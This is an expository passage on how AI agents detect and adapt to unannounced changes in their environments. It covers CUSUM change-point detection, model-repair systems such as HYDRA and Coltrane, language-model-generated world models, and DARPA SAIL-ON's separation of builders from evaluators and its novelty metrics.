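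Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which detection is learnable. The simplest is that every foreign input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and its false alarms become rare as the training examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the probability density of one of them is smooth. These results help explain why detectors work well on benchmarks whose foreign images look very different from the familiar ones.

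Every such guarantee depends on an assumption about novelty that the builder makes beforehand. The builder must choose the features, a measure of distance and a minimum gap, but doesn't have to list what might appear. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### The CUSUM procedure

When familiar and foreign inputs overlap, a stream of inputs may still show a change that a single input can't. The model already includes 12-hour trips on the convoy's short road, so one such trip is no evidence of raiders. But if these trips become three times as common, the records will eventually show it. Detecting such a shift is called change-point detection. One standard approach compares the latest k observations with the k before them, which, as Dietterich notes, delays detection by k steps.

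The engineer's classic alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs a model Q of the old behaviour and a model P of the new one. After each observation x, it updates a running total S, which starts at zero:

new S = max( 0, old S + ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) )

An observation that is more likely under P than under Q raises the total, S, and one that is more likely under Q lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

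For example, *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni et al., 2021) describes an agent for the board game Monopoly that won about 76.5 percent of its games under normal rules and 28.9 percent after one group of hidden rule changes. If Q and P are these two win rates, a loss adds ln(0.711/0.235), or 1.11, and a win adds ln(0.289/0.765), or −0.97. Suppose h is 5.5 and the agent loses two games, wins one and then loses four more. The running total goes to 1.11, 2.21, 1.24, 2.35, 3.46, 4.56 and 5.67, so the alarm sounds after the seventh game.

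The floor at zero is essential because without it the total would fall by about 0.48 per normal game. After 1,000 normal games, it would be near −485, and the agent would have to play about 960 games under the new rules just to bring it back to zero.

### Lorden's bound on the delay

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out the best possible exchange between the two. If γ is the average time between false alarms, then for large γ no procedure can have a worst-case average delay much below

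ln γ / D(P, Q)

where D(P, Q) is the relative entropy of the new behaviour from the old. CUSUM achieves this bound, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no procedure does better by Lorden's measure at any value of γ, provided that P and Q are correct and the observations are independent.

The table applies the formula to two drops in the Monopoly agent's win rate, at a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 games. The last column gives approximate delays for a CUSUM with its threshold set to produce that rate.

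| Win rate after the change | Relative entropy | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay of a tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.9% | 0.51 | 14 games | 10 games |
| 71.1% | 0.0077 | 900 games | 200 games |

The two delays differ because Lorden's formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The formula corresponds to a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, which for the smaller fall would give a false alarm only about once in 130,000 games. A builder who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 games can set the threshold a little above 2 and detect the change much sooner. The formula gives a usable rough estimate of the delay when the change is large, but the estimate can be several times too high when the change is small.

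An agent that monitors only its results must get worse results before it can begin to adapt. With the tuned CUSUM, the large fall leads to about 5 fewer wins before the alarm, and the small one to about 10 fewer. The small fall does more damage because it takes longer to detect. By the formula, halving a small change makes the delay about four times as long and so doubles the loss before the alarm. The Monopoly agent's trials lasted only 100 games, so in most of them a fall to 71.1 percent would have gone unnoticed.

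CUSUM can still be far quicker than ordinary learning. In the earlier example, where the probability of reaching the good state dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, an agent that averaged over all its records needed 700 trials before its uncertainty set contained the new value. A CUSUM designed for that drop detects it in about 4 trials, again with one false alarm per 1,000 trials. The agent could then discard its old records.

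CUSUM requires P, the behaviour after the change, but in an open world nobody knows P in advance. A wrong guess makes the delay longer. A detector tuned to a fall to 28.9 percent takes about 340 games to detect a fall to 71.1 percent, while one tuned to 71.1 percent takes about 18 games to detect a fall to 28.9 percent. Tuning for a small change, or running several detectors at once, is therefore safer. A detector tuned only to falls will also miss a change that helps the agent, such as another group of rule changes after which the Monopoly agent won 94 percent of its games.

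### Checking expectations instead of results

These delays apply to an agent that learns only whether it won each game. An agent that predicts details gets many more observations, because it can compare each prediction with what happens. Suppose somebody loads a die so that a six comes up one time in three. The effect on the win rate may be tiny, but the relative entropy per roll is 0.082. If a game has 200 rolls and the builder allows one false alarm per 1,000 games, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 150 rolls, which is less than one game.

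Watching many quantities at once adds little to the detection delay. With 50 detectors instead of one, each must have a false-alarm rate 50 times lower to keep the overall rate the same. This adds ln 50, or 3.9, to the threshold, and raises the delay for the loaded die from about 150 to about 195 rolls. If the agent expects an exact value, such as a fixed rent, one payment is enough to reveal a change.

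The Monopoly agent kept expected values for rents, dice and other attributes of the game and compared them with what it observed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that it correctly detected changed attributes in 75 to 90 percent of trials, but new kinds of object or action in only 40 to 48 percent. In about half of the trials, it missed even the changes that cut its win rate to 28.9 percent. A CUSUM on the win rate would probably have caught many of these, if the change came early enough in the trial. Monitoring results is slower than checking detailed predictions, but it can also detect changes in things the agent makes no predictions about.

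A learned world model can widen the range of predictions. It is a neural network that predicts the next observation from earlier observations and the agent's action, so nobody has to write the expectations by hand. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses the mismatch between the state such a model predicts and the state it infers from the actual observation as an anomaly score. Herremans and colleagues used a similar signal in their robot arm's rule to stop looking ahead wherever copies of the learned model disagree.

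World models raise false alarms in situations that are merely rare, because their predictions are poor there too. And if the network learned to ignore part of the image because it never mattered in training, a change in that part may produce no mismatch between prediction and observation.

Sometimes a gap in the model makes detection easy. The convoy's model gave a 30-hour trip on the long road a probability of zero. If one occurs, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is infinite for any P that gives it a positive probability, so a CUSUM raises an alarm after that one trip. By then the convoy has lost a day, and the alarm does not indicate that a bridge is missing or that the short road is still open.

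## Repairing the model while the agent keeps acting

An agent can learn from an alarm that its model is wrong, but not what to change. Many planning systems replan after a failed action, observing the current state and computing a new plan with the old model. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, point out that replanning assumes the model is still accurate enough and that the failure came from noise or a rare event. A convoy that is delayed a day by the demolished bridge and replans with its old travel times will choose the long road again. To stop repeating the error, the agent has to change the model, usually in the middle of its task and with few observations.

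### Predict, compare, repair, replan

Agents that repair their models mostly follow the same loop:

1. Predict what each action will do.
2. Compare the prediction with what happened.
3. If they differ by more than a set amount, propose changes to the model that would explain the difference.
4. Test the proposals against recorded observations or with new experiments.
5. Replan with the best of them and carry on.

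A surprise often has several possible explanations. *A domain-independent framework for effective experimentation in planning* gives this as the reason a planning system must experiment. Suppose the convoy's trip on the long road took 30 hours instead of 6. The long road may now always take 30 hours, every road in the district may take five times as long, or the convoy may have met a one-in-a-hundred accident. The cautious planner from earlier, which minimizes the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, would avoid the long road if it accepted the first explanation. Under either of the others, it would go back to the broken bridge. A single 4-hour trip on the short road would rule out the district-wide slowdown, but ruling out the accident would take another trip on the long road or a scout.

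An agent can also cope without changing its model. OpenMIND, which David Musliner and colleagues described in 2021, uses strategies driven by hypotheses about what has changed. Mohan and colleagues contrast it with their own agent, which also rewrites the planning model. The designs below all revise part of the agent's knowledge and differ mainly in how much of it they allow to change.

### Overwriting known quantities

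The simplest repair is to replace a number already in the model. The Monopoly agent of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues scores the position after each possible move by adding four amounts: the value of its unmortgaged properties, its expected rent balance over the next five turns, the same balance over five circuits of the board, and the gain from completing a colour set. It discards any move that could leave it unable to pay the highest rent it might face in the next round, then picks the highest-scoring move that remains.

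The formula takes rents, dice probabilities and other attributes of the game as inputs. The agent reads some of these from the game state and infers others from the results of its own actions, such as selling a property. It also keeps a running estimate of how often each die shows each number. When an attribute changes, the agent puts the new value into the formula and keeps playing, so it doesn't need to search for an explanation.

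An outside team tested the agent against three baseline players, with three types of hidden rule change. Class novelties add new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties change values such as rents, and representation novelties move properties or change their colour sets.

| Hidden change | Agent | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 64.9% | 61.9% |
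| Class, hard | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues label these figures as win rates, but in the text they call the hard class result "novelty reaction performance", which they define as the agent's win rate after the change divided by a baseline agent's win rate before it. The figures are probably plain win rates, because ratios would not fit the strong performance the researchers describe. A baseline player wins about a quarter of its games against three equally skilled opponents, so if the figures were ratios, the agent would have won less than a quarter of its games under every rule change, even the easy ones.

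The agent won 75 percent of games after attribute changes and 78 percent after representation changes, averaged over the three levels of difficulty, which is about as many as under normal rules. After class changes it won 55 percent, and its lead over the best competitor shrank from 13 points under normal rules to less than one. One would expect this pattern if the agent can replace a value in its formula but cannot add a term for a new kind of property. The evidence is indirect, though, because the evaluators kept the details of the changes hidden and the researchers did not test a version of the agent with its updates switched off.

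### Searching for the number that changed

An agent that sees only the effects of a change has to work out which number to replace. HYDRA, the agent framework of Mohan and colleagues, does this by search. Its model is in PDDL+, a planning language that describes the agent's actions and also events and continuous processes outside its control, such as a ball falling under gravity. After acting, HYDRA simulates its plan under the model and scores the mismatch with what it observed:

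C = (1/n) × Σ γ^i × ‖ observed state i − predicted state i ‖

Here n is the number of states, the bars denote the distance between two states, and γ is a discount factor below one. γ gives later states less weight because small sensing and rounding errors add up over time. If C exceeds a threshold set by the designer, HYDRA starts looking for a repair.

A repair is a series of small steps, each of which raises or lowers one quantity in the model by a fixed amount. The designer chooses the quantities and the step sizes. HYDRA starts from the unchanged model, adds steps one at a time, and simulates the plan again under each altered model. It prioritizes repairs that are short and leave little mismatch, and it stops when C falls below the threshold.

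In CartPole++, a three-dimensional simulation, the agent pushes a cart in four directions to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. After the seventh episode, the cart became ten times heavier. HYDRA's performance fell to about 40 percent, then returned to nearly 100 percent in as few as six episodes. A deep Q-network, which learns the value of actions from experience and has no explicit model, fell to about 20 percent and, with continued learning, reached only about 40 percent after 300 episodes. One of HYDRA's repairs correctly raised the cart's mass in its model from 1 to 10 and changed nothing else.

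The comparison favours HYDRA because it started with correct equations and had to fix only one number in them, while the network had to relearn a whole policy. The result therefore shows how useful correct equations are, but not what HYDRA would do if the equations themselves stopped holding.

The search can become very large. The designers' list for CartPole++ contains 14 quantities, and a nine-step repair can change them in about 36 million ways. A faster version of HYDRA changes only one quantity per repair, which leaves 28 possible nine-step repairs. This version found a repair for the heavy cart in 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the general search. Mohan and colleagues justify the restriction by analogy with fault diagnosis, where two independent faults are much rarer than one.

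Different repairs may also be hard to tell apart. Without a pole, making the cart ten times heavier changes its acceleration exactly as much as making the push ten times weaker. Each repair also takes nine steps from HYDRA's starting values. The agent can distinguish them mainly because the swinging pole moves a light cart more than a heavy one. When the researchers made the push four times stronger, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong repair after one episode and corrected it after later ones.

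HYDRA also adapted in two other domains. In Science Birds, a version of the Angry Birds video game, stronger gravity made the birds fall short. HYDRA recovered by the 28th of 30 episodes, though recovery time varied a lot across the five trials. In a Minecraft task where the agent had to gather materials and craft a pogo stick, each tree began to yield two to five times as many logs. HYDRA detected the change after one episode and shortened its plans. This raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000, a gain that an agent repairing its model only after failures would have missed.

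When the researchers raised gravity in CartPole++ from 9.8 to 80, HYDRA kept trying to repair its model without regaining control, even though gravity was on the list of quantities it could adjust. They attribute this to forces that no available push can overcome. Even a perfect model would not have helped without a stronger push.

Mohan and colleagues tested adaptation on changes that they expected HYDRA to handle. In their summary, they say that it adapts to changed attributes and to global changes such as gravity, but only detects new kinds of object and new interactions. For Science Birds, the repair list contains gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' resistance to damage. One of the novelties available in that domain is a storm that begins at a certain time and pushes birds off course, which none of these parameters can describe. A lower speed might approximate the storm for some shots,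 but would be wrong for shots fired before it began.

### Searching over programs

A repair language can allow new rules as well as new numerical values. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) designed *Coltrane* to recognize important changes immediately and work out their nature from limited observations. Coltrane writes its hypotheses as probabilistic programs, which can include random events such as dice rolls. When it observes something unexpected, it searches for a change to its program that explains the observation, weighs competing changes by Bayesian and statistical inference, and plans with the revised program. The researchers demonstrated the framework on Monopoly with altered rules.

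A simplified version of such a search gives each edit to the program a score:

score of an edit = 2^(−length of the edit) × probability of the observations under the edited program

If an agent expects to pay $10 in rent but pays $20, several rule changes could explain the difference. "All rents have doubled" might take six symbols to write, "this property's rent has doubled" eight, and "all rents double after round ten" twelve. If each extra symbol halves an explanation's prior probability, the first is favored by 4 to 1 over the second and 64 to 1 over the third. If the agent then pays the normal rent on another property in round eleven, only the second explanation fits both payments.

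The penalty for length also protects the agent against bad luck. An edit that takes five symbols and makes sixes twice as likely starts with 1/32 of the unchanged program's score. Each six doubles the edit's relative score, so five sixes in a row only make the two scores equal.

Coltrane chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and runs more simulations of the promising ones. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had rejected this method for their own Monopoly agent because dice, cards, auctions and opponents' decisions create too many branches, and they doubted that enough simulations would fit into the three-hour limit per game. Coltrane guides the search with heuristics that adapt to the situation, and converts new knowledge into a form that its planner can use quickly. Any agent that relies on first principles after a change has to manage this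 computational load, because the shortcuts it learned earlier may no longer hold.

### Learning a new skill when planning fails

Sometimes an agent knows too little to write down any repair that leads to a working plan. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues give their agent a series of strategies for this, with reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) as the last resort. Their agent also crafts a pogo stick in a world based on Minecraft, where it must obtain wood, rubber, diamonds and platinum, trade with some characters and compete with a rival.

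The agent's planning model consists of operators. Each operator specifies an action's preconditions and the effects it should have, and is linked to a routine that carries out the action. If only some of the expected effects occur, the agent rewrites the operator to match what it saw and replans. If none occur, it may try the action again, look for a missing precondition, or test related actions for unexpected effects. For example, if the agent can no longer break trees by hand, it can try holding a tool, because it knows that other materials require one.

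If these strategies fail, the agent learns a new routine. It receives a reward for reaching a state that has the failed operator's intended effects and from which the planner can complete the task, so it has to learn only the missing step.

In one of the tests, a new kind of tree, the birch, appeared alongside the familiar oaks, but only the oaks gave rubber. The version without the learner often gave up after choosing a birch. The learner surprised the researchers by cutting down every birch, which left the planner with only oaks to choose from. Nobody had written this repair, and the symbolic model never gained the rule "birches give no rubber".

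Goel and colleagues first tested the learner on four changes designed to defeat the rest of the architecture. The agent completed 0 to 5 percent of the tasks without the learner and 10 to 59 percent with it. They then ran the whole agent on 288 novelties, with three series of 50 tasks for each. After the change, it completed 64.4 percent of tasks without the learner and 66.6 percent with it. They ran each version only once, so the two-point difference may be chance. A planner with no way of handling novelty scored within 15 percent of their agent before the changes and much lower after them.

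Adding components did not always help. A neural network that monitored other characters for unusual behaviour improved detection, but the version with both this monitor and the learner completed only 61.9 percent of tasks. The researchers suggest that the learner's exploration changed how other characters behaved and the monitor flagged these changes as novelties, so the agent spent even more time exploring.

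The results by type of change show that detection may have little to do with recovery. These figures are for the version without either component, and they count a detection only if the agent raised no earlier false alarm.

| Type of change | Correctly detected | Tasks completed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| New behaviour by known characters | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| New fixed relations, such as where traders appear | 96.3% | 48.4% |
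| Changes to the whole environment, such as wind | 92.2% | 41.1% |

The agent missed many changes in other characters' behaviour but usually finished the task anyway, presumably because most of the changes did not affect it. In a related case, the rival began to mine diamonds first, which could have left the agent without any. The agent did well without noticing because its planner happened to put diamonds first too. It almost always noticed the changed relations but then completed fewer than half of its tasks.

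### Who wrote the list of permitted repairs?

In each of these designs, a person decided in advance which changes the agent could make to its model. The Monopoly agent can update the attributes in its formula, HYDRA can adjust the quantities on its designer's list, and Coltrane can write whatever its programming language can express. Goel and colleagues' agent can combine the properties, relations and actions in its knowledge base, but it cannot handle novel concepts. Goel and colleagues call an agent's means of representation a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and accept that designers must to some extent anticipate novelty when they give the agent its first categories.

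The objection is therefore that repair has only moved the original limit, because the agent can reach only a fixed set of repaired models, just as the robust planner was protected only against a fixed set of models.

Defenders can answer that the second set may be far larger than its authors could have listed. HYDRA's designers wrote down only 14 quantities, which give 36 million combinations. With 20 possible preconditions, an agent can form over a million sets of requirements for an action. One repair may also cover many causes, since a cart mass of 10 is the right correction for a load of sand, a layer of ice or a different cart. Likewise, a convoy that can revise its estimate of a road's travel time can avoid the demolished bridge without any concept of bridges or demolition. Without those concepts, however, it would not know that bridging equipment could help or that other roads over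 the same bridge were also blocked.

The experiments support this answer for changes that the building blocks can describe. HYDRA found the right mass, and the Monopoly agent kept its win rate when rents and positions changed. For new kinds of things, the evidence favours the objection. The Monopoly agent lost its lead after class changes, and HYDRA detected new kinds of object without adapting its model to them. The birch tree case is a partial exception because the learner invented a policy nobody had described, though it used only actions it already had.

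The overall result of Goel and colleagues is harder to interpret, because the scores combine novelties that the developers knew while they built the agent (216 of the 288) with novelties that an outside team hid from them. The hidden novelties still make the test stronger than HYDRA's.

An agent may also fail to find a repair that its language can express. In another of Goel and colleagues' tests, the agent could get rubber only by breaking the tap that it had fixed to a tree. Its language included breaking, taps and trees, so the repair needed no new concept. But to keep the search manageable, the developers had let the agent try variations only of actions that involve a single object, and this one involved two. The agent gave up unless its rival cut down the tree, which rarely happened. When it did, the agent broke the tap to move it elsewhere, unexpectedly received rubber, and added this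 effect to its model.

A richer language makes such restrictions more necessary because it adds candidates faster than it adds evidence. An agent that observes only wins and losses needs at least 26 games to single out one of 36 million candidates, even if every game rules out half of those remaining. HYDRA needs far fewer episodes because each one gives it a long record of positions and angles. More detailed observations therefore allow a larger repair language, but the builder still has to choose which candidates the agent tries first.

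Novelties, like repairs, can be combined. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment in which changes to the layout, objects, recipes, actions, dynamics and costs can occur together. HYDRA's faster search could not represent a cart that becomes heavier while its motor becomes weaker, although both quantities are on its list. Its general search could represent both changes together, but would take longer. *NovelGym* also describes two agents that depend less on a handwritten model. WorldCloner learns a symbolic model of the normal world and uses it to detect changes, and SPOTTER learns new operators when its planner cannot solve the task.

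Experiments can do lasting damage too. Goel and colleagues warn that if a task does not restart and some actions are irreversible, the learner may eliminate every way to complete the task while it explores. Cutting down all the birches did no harm in their tests because the task still needed only an oak. If a later step had required birch wood, the same repair would have made the task impossible.

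### Language models as the source of repairs

A language model can propose repairs that no engineer wrote into the agent, because its training text mentions a wide range of causes, including potatoes in tailpipes and demolished bridges. It can also write a new model in a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which can express any rule a computer can follow.

In *WorldCoder* (2024), Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis used a language model in this way. Their agent writes a Python program to explain its observations and revises the program when new observations contradict it. In grid worlds and other planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could transfer knowledge to a new environment by editing the program.

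*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), by Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues, applied the idea to ten board and card games, four of them invented for the study so that they could not have appeared in the language model's training data. The language model turned a written description of the rules and some sample games into a program, which tree search then used to choose moves. In nine of the ten games, the resulting agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model of that year, which chose its moves directly. This is good evidence that a language model can build a usable model of an unfamiliar world. But the language model was given a description of the rules, whereas an agent in an open world has to infer a change from its effects.

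Other researchers use language models to repair planning models written in PDDL, the family of languages that includes HYDRA's. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), one component is a language model instructed to rethink the whole abstraction behind a planning problem and correct its objects, actions and goals. It must also "stay within classical solver-compatible PDDL only", so that an ordinary planner can use the result. Classical PDDL has no processes that run outside the agent's control, so even a language model that correctly guessed that a storm was pushing the birds off course could not write the storm into the planning model as a continuous process.

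*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) evaluates repairs made by open-weight language models and reports precision and recall, among other measures, which require a correct answer for comparison. An agent in a changed world has no such answer, so it has to judge a proposed repair by whether the repaired model predicts what happens next.

That test is especially important for a language model, because it can produce a convincing explanation for almost any single surprise. After the convoy's 30-hour trip, it might suggest a demolished bridge, a flood, a navigation error or an ambush. The old travel records fit all four equally well, so the agent needs a new observation to choose between them, such as a scout's report from the river. If the agent's sensors record only travel times, it may be able to add all four explanations to its model but have no way to find out which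 one is true.

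## Testing agents on novelties their builders have not seen

Developers who choose the changes for their own tests can show little about how an agent copes with changes they never thought of. Mohan and colleagues, for example, tested HYDRA's adaptation on changes they expected it to handle. Even developers who try to be fair write the agent's code knowing what the changes will be. In a convincing test, one group builds the agent, and another chooses the changes and keeps them secret from the builders. DARPA organized its open-world program, SAIL-ON, around this separation.

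### Why DARPA separated builders from evaluators

DARPA's main reason for the program was military. *SAIL-ON*, the agency's short summary of the finished program, contrasts chess and Go, where AI systems outplay the best human players, with the conditions troops face, such as an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

The Defense Sciences Office also gave technical reasons in its call for proposals. Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, had failed partly because they needed expensive updates whenever the world changed. Self-driving cars could handle a new situation only after being retrained on many miles of driving that included it. Researchers who studied novelty usually tested agents on novelties they had invented themselves, and they had no systematic way to measure novelty. Holder and colleagues, who include the program's manager, add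 that such tests misrepresent what an agent can do in an open world.

DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. The evaluation teams wrote novelty generators, programs that alter a game or some other task. In its call for proposals, DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that pick from a long list of prepared situations. It told evaluators that their most important challenge was to keep the novelties hard for both the agents and the researchers who built them to predict. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!* describes software that connects an agent to a separate evaluation server, which lets evaluators run a test without giving it to the agent's builders.

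DARPA also required each agent to work in several domains, which makes it harder to write special code for every possible change in a single game. The five interactive domains were Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom. Others were perceptual, such as recognizing images or human activities. The program held three major evaluations, and each added domains and types of novelty. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a military one.

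### The eight types of novelty

The program sorted possible changes into a hierarchy. Holder and colleagues give its final version, with an example from chess for each type.

| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
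| Relations | Fixed relationships between several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes one of the player's own |
| Environment | Features that do not belong to any particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
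| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Objects, agents and actions concern single things, while relations and interactions concern several things at once. The last three types are "complex phenomena". Every type covers new classes, new attributes and new representations.

The list changed during the program. The 2019 call presented only a prototype and invited applicants to correct it. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that replaces "environment" with "rules" and spreads the eight types over the program's three phases, starting with objects.

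The same change can be a hard test for one agent and a trivial one for another, because novelty is relative to an agent's model. *NovelGym* (Goel et al.) defines something as novel for an agent if the agent has never experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. For example, mirroring the layout of a room may be novel for a robot that follows a stored map, but not for one that navigates with a distance sensor.

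### How a trial works

Before a trial, the agent under test and a baseline agent both train on the normal version of the task. The baseline is a strong agent with no methods for handling novelty. Both agents then work through a series of episodes, such as games or images. The first episodes are normal, and then the generator introduces an unannounced change. The evaluators record the scores before and after the change, and the agent under test must also report when it thinks a change has occurred. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and vary when the change occurs, so that agents can't learn to expect it at a particular episode.

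Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, had noted a lack of systematic measures for this kind of test. The program settled on three measures of detection:

- **Correct detection:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it has happened and not before.
- **False alarms:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one.
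- **Delay:** the average number of changed episodes before the agent reports the change, counted only over correctly detected trials.

Suppose an agent goes through 30 trials. It raises the alarm before the change in 6, after the change in 21, and never in 3. Its correct detection rate is 70 percent and its false-alarm rate is 20 percent. The average delay excludes the 9 failed trials, so it can be very short for an agent that notices only obvious changes.

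The length of the normal period also affects these figures. An agent with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in each normal episode gets through 10 episodes without one about 82 percent of the time, but through 40 only about 45 percent of the time. Its correct detection rate can't exceed those percentages, however well it recognizes real changes.

### Measuring recovery

The program measured performance after the change with two ratios. The first is novelty reaction performance (NRP), which came up earlier with the Monopoly agent:

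NRP = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before the change

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well in the changed world as the baseline did in the normal one. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent and the baseline do equally well after the change.

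In a hypothetical example, the baseline scores 0.60 before the change and 0.30 after it. One agent detects the change, repairs its model and averages 0.45 over all the changed episodes. A second, resilient agent neither detects the change nor adapts to it, but scores 0.58 because its method hardly depends on what changed.

| Agent | Score after the change | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
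| Adapting agent | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Resilient agent | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

The resilient agent does better on both ratios, although its correct detection rate is zero. The program also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the changed episodes, and PTI for the first and last tenths. If the adapting agent scores 0.20 in the first tenth and 0.58 in the last, while the baseline stays at 0.30, the adapting agent's PTI rises from 0.40 to 0.66, which puts it level with the resilient agent.

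Each ratio can mislead on its own. An agent whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 has lost a quarter of its performance, but its NRP in this example is 1, because the formula uses the baseline's score from before the change rather than the agent's own. If the change reduces the baseline's score to zero, any agent with a score above zero has a PTI of 1, even if it succeeds in only 2 percent of episodes. Readers therefore need both agents' raw scores from before and after the change.

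An agent with an NRP of 1 may also have missed an opportunity, because some changes make the task easier. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* argues that a fully developed open-world learner should be antifragile, meaning it gains from disruption instead of merely withstanding it. Such an agent would have an NRP above 1 if it started level with the baseline.

### What the organizers learned

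Holder and colleagues draw several lessons from the program. They summarize these lessons without giving the scores behind them, so each is worth comparing with results from individual agents.

Their first lesson is that agents can cope with novelty by combining adaptation and resilience, and that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. The Minecraft agent in the last section fits this lesson, since it often coped with changes it missed and failed after changes it noticed. Time and computation used for detection are not available for the task, so an agent has to balance the two.

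Detection is still useful, since HYDRA would never have corrected the cart's mass without an alarm. But a builder shouldn't treat an agent's detection rate as evidence of whether the agent will recover.

The organizers also found that characterization, or describing what had changed, did not significantly improve adaptation. In the final phase, agents had to describe novelties in terms of the eight types, using a language agreed with the evaluators. One possible reason is that such a label is much less specific than a repair. An agent can't work out from "the environment has changed" that gravity has doubled. If it already has the right value for gravity, it doesn't need the label. A description may still help a person decide whether to let the agent continue.

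Interactive and perceptual domains turned out to be fundamentally different. A game-playing agent gets feedback from every move and can experiment to learn more. An image classifier only receives images, so it has to request feedback, such as the correct labels for unfamiliar images. Results from one kind of domain may therefore not apply to the other.

### Allowing time to recover

The outcome of a test also depends on how long the agent is given to adapt. *NovelGym* uses four phases: training in the normal world, introduction of the change, adaptation, and final evaluation. Adaptation normally continues until the agent's performance meets a set criterion. The researchers record the success rate before the change, its immediate drop afterward, the time the agent takes to adapt, the final success rate, and how much longer or shorter the task takes to complete.

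Goel and colleagues tested two main designs on a simplified version of the pogo-stick task. A hybrid agent plans with a symbolic model and uses reinforcement learning when an action fails. A transfer agent has no planner and keeps training a neural network that was first trained in the normal world. The table gives the average number of time steps the basic version of each agent needed to adapt.

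| Change | Hybrid agent | Transfer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Trading works only from one square further away | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,200 |

In each of these cases, the agent eventually succeeded in at least 92 percent of episodes. Most of them would probably have looked like failures if the trial had ended after a few dozen episodes. Goel and colleagues conclude that even the hybrid agents need more interaction than a real robot usually gets. In their results, the basic transfer agent adapted about twice as fast as the hybrid agents when the table was on fire, although they write that the hybrid agents adapted faster to every change.

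A fifth, beneficial change added a chest containing everything needed to craft the pogo stick. The hybrid agents ignored it because they begin to learn only after an action fails, and no action failed. Goel and colleagues left these agents' scores for this change blank, reasoning that the chest was not a novelty for them. By the paper's own definition, however, the chest seems to be a novelty that the agents failed to use.

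### People and agents in NovPhy

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared people with agents in Science Birds, the game HYDRA also played, in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers designed one change for each of the eight types and combined each change with five physical scenarios, giving 40 combinations. The scenarios were hitting a target with a single force, using several forces, and making objects roll, fall or slide.

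The researchers made sure that every solution to a task had to deal with the change, and that the solution to the normal task no longer worked. A resilient agent that carried on as before would therefore fail, which makes this a purer test of adaptation than SAIL-ON's. They point out that this also makes detection trivial in principle, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working.

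The 47 volunteers were aged 20 to 35, and none was an experienced player. Each had ten trials, with one to four normal tasks followed by four changed ones. The 11 agents had 40 trials for each combination, with up to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones.

People correctly detected the change in 96 percent of trials, with an average delay of 1.07, where 1 means they noticed it in the first changed task. The best agent on this measure, a set of hand-written strategies called Datalab, did so in about 45 percent, with a delay of about eight tasks. An agent that fired at random reached about 28 percent, so part of Datalab's result may be luck. The researchers also tried 12 alarm settings for each agent and reported the most successful one. The evaluators told the seven learning agents when the change occurred, so those agents have no detection scores.

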